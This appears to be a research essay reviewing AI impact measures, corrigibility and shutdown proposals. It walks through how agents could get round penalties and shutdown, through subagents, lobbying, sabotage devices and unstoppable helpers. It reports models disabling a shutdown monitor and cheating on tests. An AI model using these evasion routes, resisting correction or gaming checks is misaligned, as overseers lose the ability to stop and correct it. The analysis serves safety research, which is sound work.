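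This differs from the blocked robot in how much of the agent's power the restriction removes. The single key keeps the robot out of every other room, whatever its goal. The block on southward moves affects only the one ability the penalty measures, and only for as long as the robot needs. Adding auxiliary rewards should help, because a restriction would have to cover more abilities to lower the penalty and so would be more likely to really limit the agent. A capable agent could still look for restrictions that affect only the abilities those rewards measure. Turner called the inconsistency a key problem for impact measures. He thought that solving it without bringing back interference or offsetting would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents.

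Armstrong came to regard the two problems as one. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he notes that the agent in the two-button grid could do without its subagent if it could stop itself from turning while it walked. It could then go straight past the red button without becoming any more able to press it. With γ = 0.95, it would reach the blue button in nine turns for a value of 0.63, compared with 0.38 if it first spent ten turns building a subagent. A subagent gives finer control, because its program can specify exactly what the agent could still achieve and under what conditions. In both cases the penalty measures what the agent could do in the future, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can redefine what is measured.

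## Penalizing power over the agent's own goal

Armstrong's subagents get around AUP because the auxiliary rewards aren't part of the agent's own goal, so the agent loses nothing when a subagent holds the agent's ability to collect them at a fixed level. In February 2020, Alexander Turner responded by proposing to drop the auxiliary rewards and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal.

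Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent is switched on. Turner thought this was a pretty good proxy for power, because hoarding resources, dodging shutdown and taking over the world would all raise the agent's ability to survive. But a subagent could also keep this ability constant while the agent gained a lot of power over people. The agent seeks that power to do its task, so Turner decided to measure its ability to do the task.

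This is based on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that goals that conflict with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them involves gaining power. If that is right, an agent that doesn't want power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true when he finished his series of posts that year.

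### Four revisions

R is the task reward, V_R(s) is the most of it the agent could collect from state s, and Q_R(s,a) is the most it could collect from s if it takes action a first. For example, a factory robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 has three options. It can make paperclips by hand for 1 point a step. It can spend one step, earning nothing, building a machine that lets it earn 3 points a step from then on. Or it can do nothing, which earns nothing and leaves the factory as it is.

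With the machine, the robot can collect 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Without it, the robot's best plan is to build it at once, so V_R is 0.9 × 30 = 27. Waiting one step first is worth 0.9 × 27 = 24.3.

Turner's first revision puts R in place of the auxiliary reward in the original formula:

λ · |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)| / Q_R(s,∅)

The penalty for building the machine now is 2.7λ/24.3, or about 0.11λ. However, the robot is also penalized for earning a point legitimately, by hand. Working by hand is worth 1 + 24.3 = 25.3, which is 1 more than waiting, so the penalty is λ/24.3, or about 0.04λ.

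The second revision therefore ignores immediate reward and compares only the reward the agent could collect afterwards. Working by hand leaves the robot in the same position as waiting, so the penalty for working by hand drops to zero. The penalty for building becomes λ(30 − 27)/24.3, or about 0.12λ.

That is small for an action that triples the robot's output, and dividing by Q_R(s,∅) makes it even smaller as the agent gets stronger. Turner thought the penalty should grow instead. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of its maximum by being more useful to its designers, but going from 90% to 99% probably means taking power away from people. His third revision divides by V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅), which is how much the agent gives up by waiting one step. For the robot this is 2.7, so the penalty for building rises to 3λ/2.7, or about 1.11λ.

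The last revision counts only increases. Suppose the robot also has a special order that pays 5 points once. After filling it, the robot can collect less than before, and the third version would deduct nearly 0.8λ for the drop. Turner saw no reason to discourage an agent from using up a one-time opportunity. The final formula is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

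where s′ is the state after action a, s″ is the state after a no-op, and E stands for the expected value. If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already optimal, the agent simply does nothing.

With λ = 20, the penalty for building the machine is 22.2 points. That makes the plan worth 27 − 22.2 = 4.8, compared with 10 for working by hand forever, so the robot works by hand. Turner wanted the agent to behave this way, doing its task with the resources it already has. But the penalty applies only once, while the machine's benefit continues forever, so the robot builds the machine at any λ below 15.3.

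### A ceiling on the penalized reward

One objection is that the agent maximizes R_AUP, not R, so it might become far better at collecting R_AUP while seeming no better at collecting R. Turner replied that this is impossible because V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) in every state, where V_AUP is the most penalized reward the agent can collect. Whatever the agent does, its penalized total is its total of R minus a nonnegative penalty, so it can't exceed the best possible total of R.

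The inequality is correct, but V_AUP may start far below V_R. With λ = 20, the factory robot's V_AUP is only 10 at the start, although V_R is already 27. If a supplier then delivered the machine for free, V_AUP would triple to 30 while V_R rose from 27 to 30. V_R starts high because it already includes the best plan the agent could carry out. Turner noted that V_AUP can still rise as far as V_R and didn't think this was a big deal. Armstrong put more weight on it because, in his view, the agent begins with huge potential power and the penalty is supposed to stop it from turning that into actual power.

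Turner also thought the new penalty would make subagents pointless. To neutralize it, a subagent has to ensure that no action leaves the agent better able to achieve R than a no-op would. The agent would seem to have no reason to want this, since R is now its own goal.

One reader answered that the actions in the formula are the agent's alone. The subagent only has to cripple the agent so that its actions make no difference, and then pursue R as hard as it can. In the factory, a second robot could lock the first in a cupboard and run the machine. If R rewards paperclips whoever makes them, V_R is 30 whether the first robot acts or does nothing. The first robot collects the full reward with no further penalty, and the inequality holds the whole time.

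### Building without falling behind

Building such a subagent should incur a large penalty, because V_R rises during the construction. Armstrong sent Turner a design that also avoids this penalty, developed from a point first raised by a reader called Ofer.

Suppose the agent needs five turns to build the subagent, which will then earn 3 points a turn. The agent first writes the subagent's program, which sets two schedules. If the subagent is finished in five turns, it restrains the agent for one turn and then starts to maximize R. If it is finished in six, it starts to maximize R immediately. Either way the earnings begin after six turns, so at the outset both schedules are worth 0.9⁶ × 30 ≈ 15.9. On each turn, continuing to build is worth as much as pausing, so the numerator of the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the agent's no-ops incur no penalty, as before.

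One detail is shaky, because if pausing is as good as the best available action, the denominator is also zero and the agent should do nothing under Turner's rule. Armstrong assumed only that building is close to optimal, which may be enough to keep the denominator above zero.

The construction exploits the comparison with a no-op, so a different baseline might help. Turner had suggested that even a randomly selected action could serve as the baseline, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent. One reader concluded that this wouldn't stop subagents, because the agent could arrange for most of its possible actions to leave the subagent working on the task.

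Turner included the construction in his own post but doubted that it was fatal. He wrote that people had often announced that some problem doomed AUP, and that it had usually turned out to be a matter of design. Armstrong countered that people had also often announced an impact measure that would work, and that he had kept finding ways to break it. Neither track record is strong evidence about the next case. In the comments, however, Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution.

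### The off-switch test

Turner tested the final formula only in the off-switch gridworld. The original one-step AUP agent had disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. Turner reports that the revised agent "only resists correction" when λ ≤ 0.125, meaning that it disables the switch at those values and accepts shutdown at any higher value. This fits the λ = 0 case, where no penalty discourages the agent from disabling the switch.

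The formula gives the agent a reason to stay put that has nothing to do with the switch, so accepting shutdown over a wider range of λ may not be progress. Suppose the agent is n moves from a goal worth 1 point, in a world where nothing else moves. It can collect γⁿ⁻¹. Moving one step closer raises this to γⁿ⁻², while waiting leaves it unchanged. The gain is γⁿ⁻²(1 − γ) and the cost of inaction is γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ), so the penalty, which is λ times their ratio, is λ/γ. The agent incurs this penalty on every move except the last, which ends the episode.

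In a world with no off switch, if the goal is nine moves away and γ = 0.996, the penalties outweigh the reward once λ is above 0.122. This is very close to Turner's threshold of 0.125. Turner noted that the penalty came from following the best policy on the way to the goal. The most likely explanation of his result is that above his threshold, the penalties for walking to the goal outweigh the reward. The agent would then also avoid an equally long walk to a harmless goal.

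### Is it a measure of power?

Shah had reached the general version of this result. He assumed a deterministic world where reward depends only on the state and some action is always better than doing nothing. The agent then incurs a penalty of λ/γ at every step of the optimal policy, whether or not it gains power in any ordinary sense. He concluded that the penalties add up to infinity, so the agent must prefer doing nothing forever. That sum leaves out the discount factor. With discounting, the penalties from the second step onward total λ/(1 − γ), or 10λ for γ = 0.9, so the agent can still follow the optimal policy if λ is small enough. But Shah's main point still holds, which is that the penalty depends on how well the agent is doing its task when it should depend on whether the agent is gaining power.

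He compared this to satisficing, in which an agent stops at a good enough result, and to quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. He preferred either of those because they are simpler.

The result is also a problem for Turner's method of choosing λ. As in Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion for μ, the designer would lower λ from a very large value until the agent did something useful. Turner argued that this is safe if the penalty for every catastrophic plan is at least, say, ten times the penalty for the most impactful reasonable plan. But the penalty for one step can't exceed λ/γ unless the step earns less immediate reward than doing nothing would. A takeover that needs only one decisive step could receive an eighth of the penalty for the nine-move walk.

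Another reader worried about the denominator, the cost of inaction. If some action available now is extremely valuable, the cost of inaction is large and the penalty for every other action shrinks. Say the factory robot gets an offer of 8 points that expires this turn. The cost of inaction rises from 2.7 to 8, and with λ = 20 the penalty for building the machine falls from 22.2 to 7.5. Building is now worth 19.5, while taking the offer and then working by hand is worth 17, so the robot turns down the offer and builds the machine. An agent that could create such opportunities for itself would have a reason to do so. Turner answered that designers can limit the size of rewards and look for odd incentives by experiment.

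The scaling causes part of the problem, so Shah also tried replacing it with a constant. If the no-op changes nothing and the agent never takes an action worse than the no-op, the agent effectively receives R(s) − k·V_R(s) in each state it reaches, for some constant k. The penalty is proportional to how good the state is for the agent's own task.

Shah's underlying objection was that an optimal agent in a predictable world never becomes "more able" to achieve its goal, because it has planned all its actions from the start. Auxiliary rewards avoid this problem because the agent isn't following the best policy for them, so its ability to collect them can rise and fall. Shah thought that without them, AUP had lost most of what made it a good proxy for power.

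Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who tells an employee to make a lot of paperclips this month but not to increase production capacity. The employee can still plan ahead and prevent problems, so the instruction doesn't simply require being shortsighted. Shah said this works only because the manager has named what is off limits. Even then, he wasn't sure whether the instruction would rule out repairing broken machines, making people work longer hours or finding a better source of steel. He was more puzzled by the idea of trying to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner agreed that these were good questions but still felt the idea had some merit.

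### Harm without power

Krakovna objected that the new penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. Breaking something usually changes how well the agent could do on random auxiliary rewards, but it changes the agent's own reward only if the task depends on the thing broken. She imagined an AI system rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escaped and caused a pandemic, the system wouldn't be penalized, because the pandemic wouldn't make it better at designing viruses. It would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that would make it better.

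Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a related gap in the second revision. The penalty leaves out immediate reward, so the design is safe only if the agent can safely get as much reward as possible in a single step. If the factory robot could strip the building's wiring and turn it into paperclips in one step, it would collect the reward and incur no penalty unless doing so also increased the reward it could earn later.

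Turner conceded that his formula was unsuitable for problems like SafeLife, where the goal is to leave green patterns alone. He was thinking of systems far more capable than people, which would realize that breaking vases gets them into trouble and avoid it for as long as people had power over them. On this view, the first priority is to stop such systems from gaining power. Krakovna wasn't convinced, because pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change can all happen without anyone taking over the world.

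This is probably the main point on which they disagree. People want to keep their own ability to get what they want, while the penalty restricts the agent's ability to get what it wants. The penalty protects people's ability only if the agent's power is what threatens them, and if V_R tracks that power. Krakovna also thought that Turner's penalty would leave the agent either doing nothing or maximizing R, depending on λ. She proposed a test with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, it does so while taking over the world, or it does nothing. A good penalty should produce the first outcome at some value of λ, instead of jumping between the other two. No one appears to have run this test.

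### One goal or many

Turner later accepted part of this criticism. In 2020 he had given a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalizing gains for other goals. A reader then asked what happens when a task takes several steps, such as moving an arm toward the wire before making a paperclip. Turner agreed that his final formula penalizes the agent for moving toward its objective and said he wasn't satisfied with it. He now thought that penalizing the average gain over many goals gave more sensible incentives.

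An average over many goals is also how Turner and colleagues went on to define power in their theoretical work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes their measure as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, it is

((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

where E now averages over many possible reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, much as Turner's second revision ignores immediate reward. Shah's constant k works out to λ(1 − γ)/γ, so with constant scaling the own-goal penalty is nearly this measure with a single goal in place of the average. A textbook on viruses helps with few goals other than designing viruses, so it adds little to the average and a lot to the own-goal penalty.

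The average is also difficult to use because somebody has to choose the goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about what it ultimately wants. An own-goal penalty avoids that problem because the goal is specified, but it then ranks options by how useful they are for R, which may have little to do with power over people. Tarsney finds the idea of power more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is also the case Turner had in mind.

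Turner's premise that agents want power only to serve their goal may not always hold either. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that power-seeking can also come from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. If a designer added such a drive to an agent but calculated the penalty from the task reward alone, V_R would leave out some of the agent's reasons for gaining power. The argument is mainly conceptual and assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't establish how often this would happen in practice.

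### Reward as a goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner rejected an assumption that his own proposal had relied on. The case for the own-goal penalty was that designers at least know the agent's goal, because they wrote the reward function. Turner now argued that reward is better understood as part of the training process, where it strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent may care about something else. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash reinforces routines for recognizing trash and putting it away, without necessarily making the robot want reward. He has since added a warning to the 2020 post that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception.

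This matters less for a planner that explicitly searches for the policy with the most R_AUP, like those in the gridworlds, because it pursues the function its designers wrote down. A neural network trained by reward may have some other goal. V_R measures how well the agent could collect R if it tried, so the agent could gain power for its own goal without getting better at R. The penalty would still influence training, but we could no longer argue that it removes the agent's motive for seeking power.

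Turner still holds this position, with some changes. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he argues that language models that cheat on tests are finding unintended solutions, which is different from wanting reward for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model to rewrite its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he considers models that pursue reward itself more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. If a model did pursue reward, R would be closer to its real goal, as the 2020 proposal assumed.

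By then Turner had lost interest in using impact measures to restrain advanced AI systems. Krakovna had also moved on and thought the work had been useful mainly for clearing up confusion.

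## Making shutdown and correction pass to successors

Besides limiting what an agent does, people can try to make sure they can switch it off, and they need to be able to stop its subagents too. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, treated stopping subagents as part of the shutdown problem from the beginning.

They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent a reason not to cooperate, because it will achieve less once it is off. The paper looks for a utility function U, the quantity whose expected value the agent maximizes, that removes this reason. U should combine U_N, the programmers' imperfect description of the task, with U_S, which rewards a safe shutdown, and it should meet five conditions:

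1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The fourth condition also applies when an agent rewrites its own program, since the new version is a successor.

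### The case against a penalty

Soares and colleagues reject a simple way to meet the fourth condition, which is to subtract points whenever the agent builds another agent without a shutdown button. The agent would still gain from an unstoppable helper, so it would look for one that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for ways around its makers' precautions, even if the makers expect the search to fail. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent that has no reason to look for a way around the precautions.

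### Utility indifference

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points. If shutting down is worth 3, the agent will try to keep people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. To prevent both, the two values have to be equal and stay equal as the agent's prospects change.

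Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps them equal automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent takes an action a, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and then acts once more. If nobody has, its utility is U_N. If somebody has, its utility is U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. After a press, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it maximizes U_S and shuts down. Before a press, the agent expects the same utility, E[U_N | not pressed; a], whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

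The same cancellation makes the agent fail the fourth condition. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 10 points, minus 1 point for the extra work if the agent gives the machines a stop function. When somebody presses the button, U_S is 0 if the machines halt and −100 if they carry on.

| Software | U_N, no press | U_S, after a press | f(a) | Total after a press |
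|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop function | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Without stop function | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because doing so gives it 10 points instead of 9, whether or not anyone presses the button. Replacing −100 with −1,000,000 doesn't change this choice, because f(a) grows by enough to cancel the difference. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, to make its successors obey shutdown commands.

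Utility indifference can also reward an agent for committing to have its shutdown button pressed after a bad outcome. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then "not pressed" implies heads, and the formula gives 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition.

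The conditions themselves are part of the difficulty. An agent that cared only about U_N would leave out the stop function, so the fourth condition conflicts with the fifth unless someone decides how much U_N the agent should give up to keep a stop function. Setting no limit is also a bad answer, because the agent might then spend all its resources on repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

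### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) applies utility indifference to agents that act over many steps. In its example, an agent runs a car factory and builds ten cars per step. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. The agent can instead build nine cars in a step and use the spare resources to lobby people to delay pressing the button.

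Holtman's safety layer adds a correction to the reward at the moment of the press:

f = V_N − V_S

V_N is what the agent could have collected if the old reward had stayed in force, and V_S is what it can collect under the new one. In simulation, an agent with enough lobbying power put off the button press indefinitely without this correction, but never lobbied once the correction was added.

Holtman's model treats subagents, people and the weather all as "physics processes", and a single function gives the probability of each next state of the world. The model therefore doesn't need to define a subagent. An agent deciding whether to start one considers the consequences, as it would for any other action.

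In one simulation, the agent could build a second line for petrol cars and put one of two helpers in charge of it. The helpers cost the same, but only one obeyed a stop signal. With the correction alone, the agent was indifferent between them, which fits the result of Soares and colleagues. Holtman then added a term that subtracts 10,000 points if an agent with the new reward could no longer collect at least 5 points from the current state. An unstoppable line would keep making ten petrol cars per step, for −20 points, while the main agent could earn at most 10 from electric cars. This would trigger the penalty, so the agent chose the stoppable helper.

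This works because the new reward counts petrol cars, whoever builds them. It doesn't count engines, so the agent has no reason to build a stop function into a helper that makes only petrol engines. Holtman suggests several remedies, such as making components with built-in stop functions the cheapest on the market. But he claims to satisfy the fourth condition mainly because he expects an uncertain future to lead agents to prefer helpers they can stop. That is plausible for a long, unpredictable project, but less so for a short, predictable job. A possible shutdown doesn't add to the uncertainty, because the correction makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button.

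Holtman has a proof that covers successors. He puts the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or someone else can change it. A successor with a different reward function would usually score worse on the agent's current one, so the agent has a reason to pass on its reward function intact, including the part that applies after the button is pressed.

The proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. Holtman shows how this assumption can fail by adding a magical cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. After Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for changing the reward function, the agent refused until the offer reached about 5,000 cars.

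Holtman also assumes that the world reacts the same way whichever reward function the agent has. When he dropped this assumption, the agent built a device that would sabotage electric car production if it ever detected an agent with only the post-press reward. The correction subtracts the reward such an agent could collect, so the device made the correction larger. The device never went off, because the real agent kept its full reward function. Like Armstrong's subagent, it affects only a calculation about an event that never happens. Holtman found a more complicated correction that removes this incentive.

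He later found an agent that provably satisfies all five conditions, plus a sixth he had added about keeping the equipment needed for shutdown, but still does some lobbying for other reasons. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* therefore makes a more cautious claim. It describes the layer as suppressing the incentive to manipulate people "partially, and sometimes fully", and lists subagents without a stop button among the remaining concerns.

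### What counts as being in control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control by what happens when a person asks for a shutdown. In their model, the agent acts, a person either requests a shutdown or doesn't, and then the agent responds. A variable S records whether the agent and all its subagents have stopped, so an agent that turns itself off but leaves a subagent running hasn't shut down.

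They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience means that the agent and its subagents are certain to stop if the person requests it.
- Vigilance means that the person requests a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, in expectation, than stopping it. The agent has to ensure this, so it can't deceive the person or hide information they need.
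- Caution means that shutting the agent down would leave the person no worse off, in expectation, than some neutral level, which they set at zero.

Obedience depends on how the agent would respond to a shutdown request, even if nobody makes one. Formally, it requires P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and "do" means that we suppose the request arrives, whatever the person would really have done. The agent therefore becomes disobedient as soon as it starts an unstoppable helper, even if nobody tries to stop the helper.

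An agent without caution could make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over an electricity network so that switching the agent off would cause a disaster. A vigilant person would then never request a shutdown.

Any shutdown instructable agent has an expected value of at least zero for the person. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person requests a shutdown and an obedient agent stops. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which is worth at least zero by the caution requirement.

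To design such an agent, Carey and Everitt examine causal indifference, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximizes

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

where R_N and R_S play the same roles as U_N and U_S. The agent prepares for both possibilities but can't gain by changing how likely they are. On the building site, leaving out the stop function is now worth 10 − 100 = −90, and including it is worth 9 + 0 = 9, so the agent includes it. The arm that presses the button on tails no longer helps either, because imagining that nobody presses the button doesn't change how the coin lands.

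The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The penalty for failing to shut down must be large enough, the agent must have some way to be obedient, and its indifference to the request must be enough to keep the person vigilant and the agent cautious. The third assumption is doubtful, because causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also tries to account for both possibilities, that the shutdown button is pressed and that it isn't. It divides the agent into two utility maximizers that must agree on every action. This is meant to keep the agent from interfering with shutdown before the button is pressed, for example by creating child agents that resist shutdown.

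Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes reward subject to their three requirements. They acknowledge that checking vigilance and caution directly would require the person's true utility function, and a designer who had that could tell the agent to maximize it. As a substitute for checking caution directly, they suggest impact penalties such as AUP, but a subagent can weaken these penalties. They also note that researchers have paid little attention to defining shutdown, which matters most when a system has handed its work to other agents.

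### Agents that don't mind when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley aims for less than full corrigibility. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's whole "life" up to its shutdown. The agent has preferences between lives of equal length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are, meaning that it chooses between those at random.

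Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent that likes paperclips would make 10 if it ran until five o'clock and 20 if it ran until six. It could spend one paperclip to make a five o'clock shutdown less likely. It would then have 9 if it stopped at five and 19 if it stopped at six, which is worse in both cases, so the agent doesn't spend the paperclip.

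The proposed training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, and hides their earlier choices from them. Their best strategy is to vary the length at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes gridworld experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way. The agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer.

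Neither paper tries to solve the successor problem. Thornley has conceded that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down, but he offers two reasons for optimism. The easiest way for an AI system to make another one is to copy itself, and an exact copy would share the original's indifference to shutdown. To make a capable helper without that trait, the agent would probably have to train one. People could watch for such training, and the agent would face its own problem of aligning the helper. Thornley also argues that since these agents won't accept a loss to avoid shutdown, they won't accept one to create subagents secretly, so people will probably notice.

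The second argument is weaker than the first. It applies only to an agent that hides a helper to stay switched on. An agent might also hide a helper so that the helper can keep making paperclips, which doesn't affect how long the agent itself runs. POST doesn't rule out making sacrifices to do that. The argument about copies also doesn't apply to helpers that need no training, such as an ordinary script that repeats a task.

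### Extending the goal to new agents

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticizes POST because an agent that ignores how likely each length is will give a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as much weight as a certainty. His alternative changes the agent's goal. He first gives the agent a way to refuse any correction without setting back its original goal, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent one. He then rewards each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent takes the same actions as before but accepts corrections. It considers only its immediate reward, although that reward includes a prediction of long-term results.

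Hudson extends the free refusal to cover corrections of any agent descended from the first, including subagents and successors. This removes the agent's reason to prefer helpers that nobody can correct. He then subtracts a penalty for creating an uncorrectable helper, larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values any action can have. This resembles the penalty that Soares and colleagues rejected, but the agent now has much less reason to look for a way around it.

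Hudson proves that all later agents inherit the resulting goal. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create agents without this property. He suggests that, for the near future, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Launching an existing program would not be on that list.

He tested the basic version on three language models. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, although they cheated about as often as before. The experiment didn't involve subagents.

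### Ranked objectives and the limits of checking

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a safety objective.

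The model includes an action that starts a new agent. Nayebi meets the fourth condition by defining this action so that the new agent inherits all five objectives. Inheritance is an assumption about how the software works, so the agent's preferences don't have to produce it. The assumption is necessary because the objective that limits large effects is a version of AUP with the stepwise baseline, which can miss what a subagent does later.

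Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability that an agent with imperfectly learned objectives will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible over several steps. The conditions are much stricter than they look, because they require γ to be below 1/9. The proof requires all three safety margins to be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. The smallest margin is at most α₄, the weight on avoiding large effects. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B is more than 4α₄. γ/(1 − γ) must therefore be below 1/8, which gives the limit of 1/9 on γ.

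Such an agent barely looks ahead, because a reward three steps away counts for less than 0.0014 of its full value. The bound also multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that grows with every step. With γ = 0.1, that factor is over a billion after ten steps, so the bound is useful only if the errors are almost zero.

Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent, so that nobody can rely on inheritance. No general method can then decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can tell for every other program whether it will eventually stop. An agent could run an arbitrary program and disable its off switch only if that program stops. A method that could always tell whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could also tell whether any program will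 stop.

Simple agents can still be easy to verify, and Nayebi shows that the problem becomes tractable if the check covers only a limited number of steps. A randomized test can then give an answer in polynomial time without revealing the agent's private data. But a successor would pass this test if it behaved well for all of those steps and disabled its off switch one step later.

### A helper started an hour before shutdown

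To compare the proposals, suppose an agent starts a helper at four o'clock and its operators switch the agent off at five. As in the building site example, a helper is worth 10 points without a stop function and 9 with one, and U_S subtracts 100 points if the helper keeps running after the shutdown.

| Proposal | Helper that the agent starts | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | without a stop function | none, since it saves 1 point |
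| Holtman's layer with the extra term | with a stop function | the post-press reward counts the helper's work as harmful |
| Causal indifference | with a stop function | U_S reflects whether the helper stops |
| Thornley's POST | probably without a stop function | the agent values what the helper does after five |
| Hudson's extended goal | with a stop function | starting the other helper is on the list of penalized actions |
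| Nayebi's ranked objectives | with a stop function, after approval | the software makes every new agent inherit the objectives |

POST does badly because it concerns only how long the agent itself runs. Suppose the helper could earn another 10 points in the evening. If the agent is shut down at five, an unstoppable helper earns 20 points and a stoppable one earns 9. The agent therefore prefers the unstoppable helper, even though it has no preference about its own shutdown. If the helper is an exact copy of the agent, it will accept being switched off, but it will still be working at six unless somebody knows it exists and switches it off too.

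A stop function is also useful only if the command reaches the helper. In Holtman's simulation, the main agent sends the stop signal after the press, and the helper stops one step later. If the operators cut the main agent's power at five, it can't send the signal, so the helper would need to take commands directly from the operators or stop by itself when it no longer hears from the main agent. An arrangement like this is necessary to meet Carey and Everitt's definition, under which shutdown is complete only when the helper has stopped. The question doesn't arise in Nayebi's game, which ends for everyone as soon as either the agent or the person chooses shutdown.

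None of these proposals has been tested in an experiment where a trained agent creates a helper and people then try to shut both down. Holtman's simulation comes closest, but his agent was a planner with perfect knowledge of a toy world. Shutdown tests in general are becoming easier to produce. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recorded agent trajectories into shutdown tests. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian authorities could lose control of AI systems, warns that limited tests of individual agents can't establish that people can correct a whole system. The test it proposes would need agents that people can shut down and that create their own successors.

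## Training agents on approval of single steps

Impact penalties and shutdown rules apply to agents that plan ahead, so an agent can still gain by planning around them. Another method removes that gain by rewarding each step only for an overseer's approval. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, considers where a step could lead and rates it as the agent takes it. The agent gets no extra reward for a step that makes later steps more rewarding.

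### Hugh and Arthur

The idea comes from Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014). Christiano imagines a person called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would consider good, even if a stronger player would choose others.

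An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano thought this limit could still be quite high. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after hours of study with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and billions of these could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

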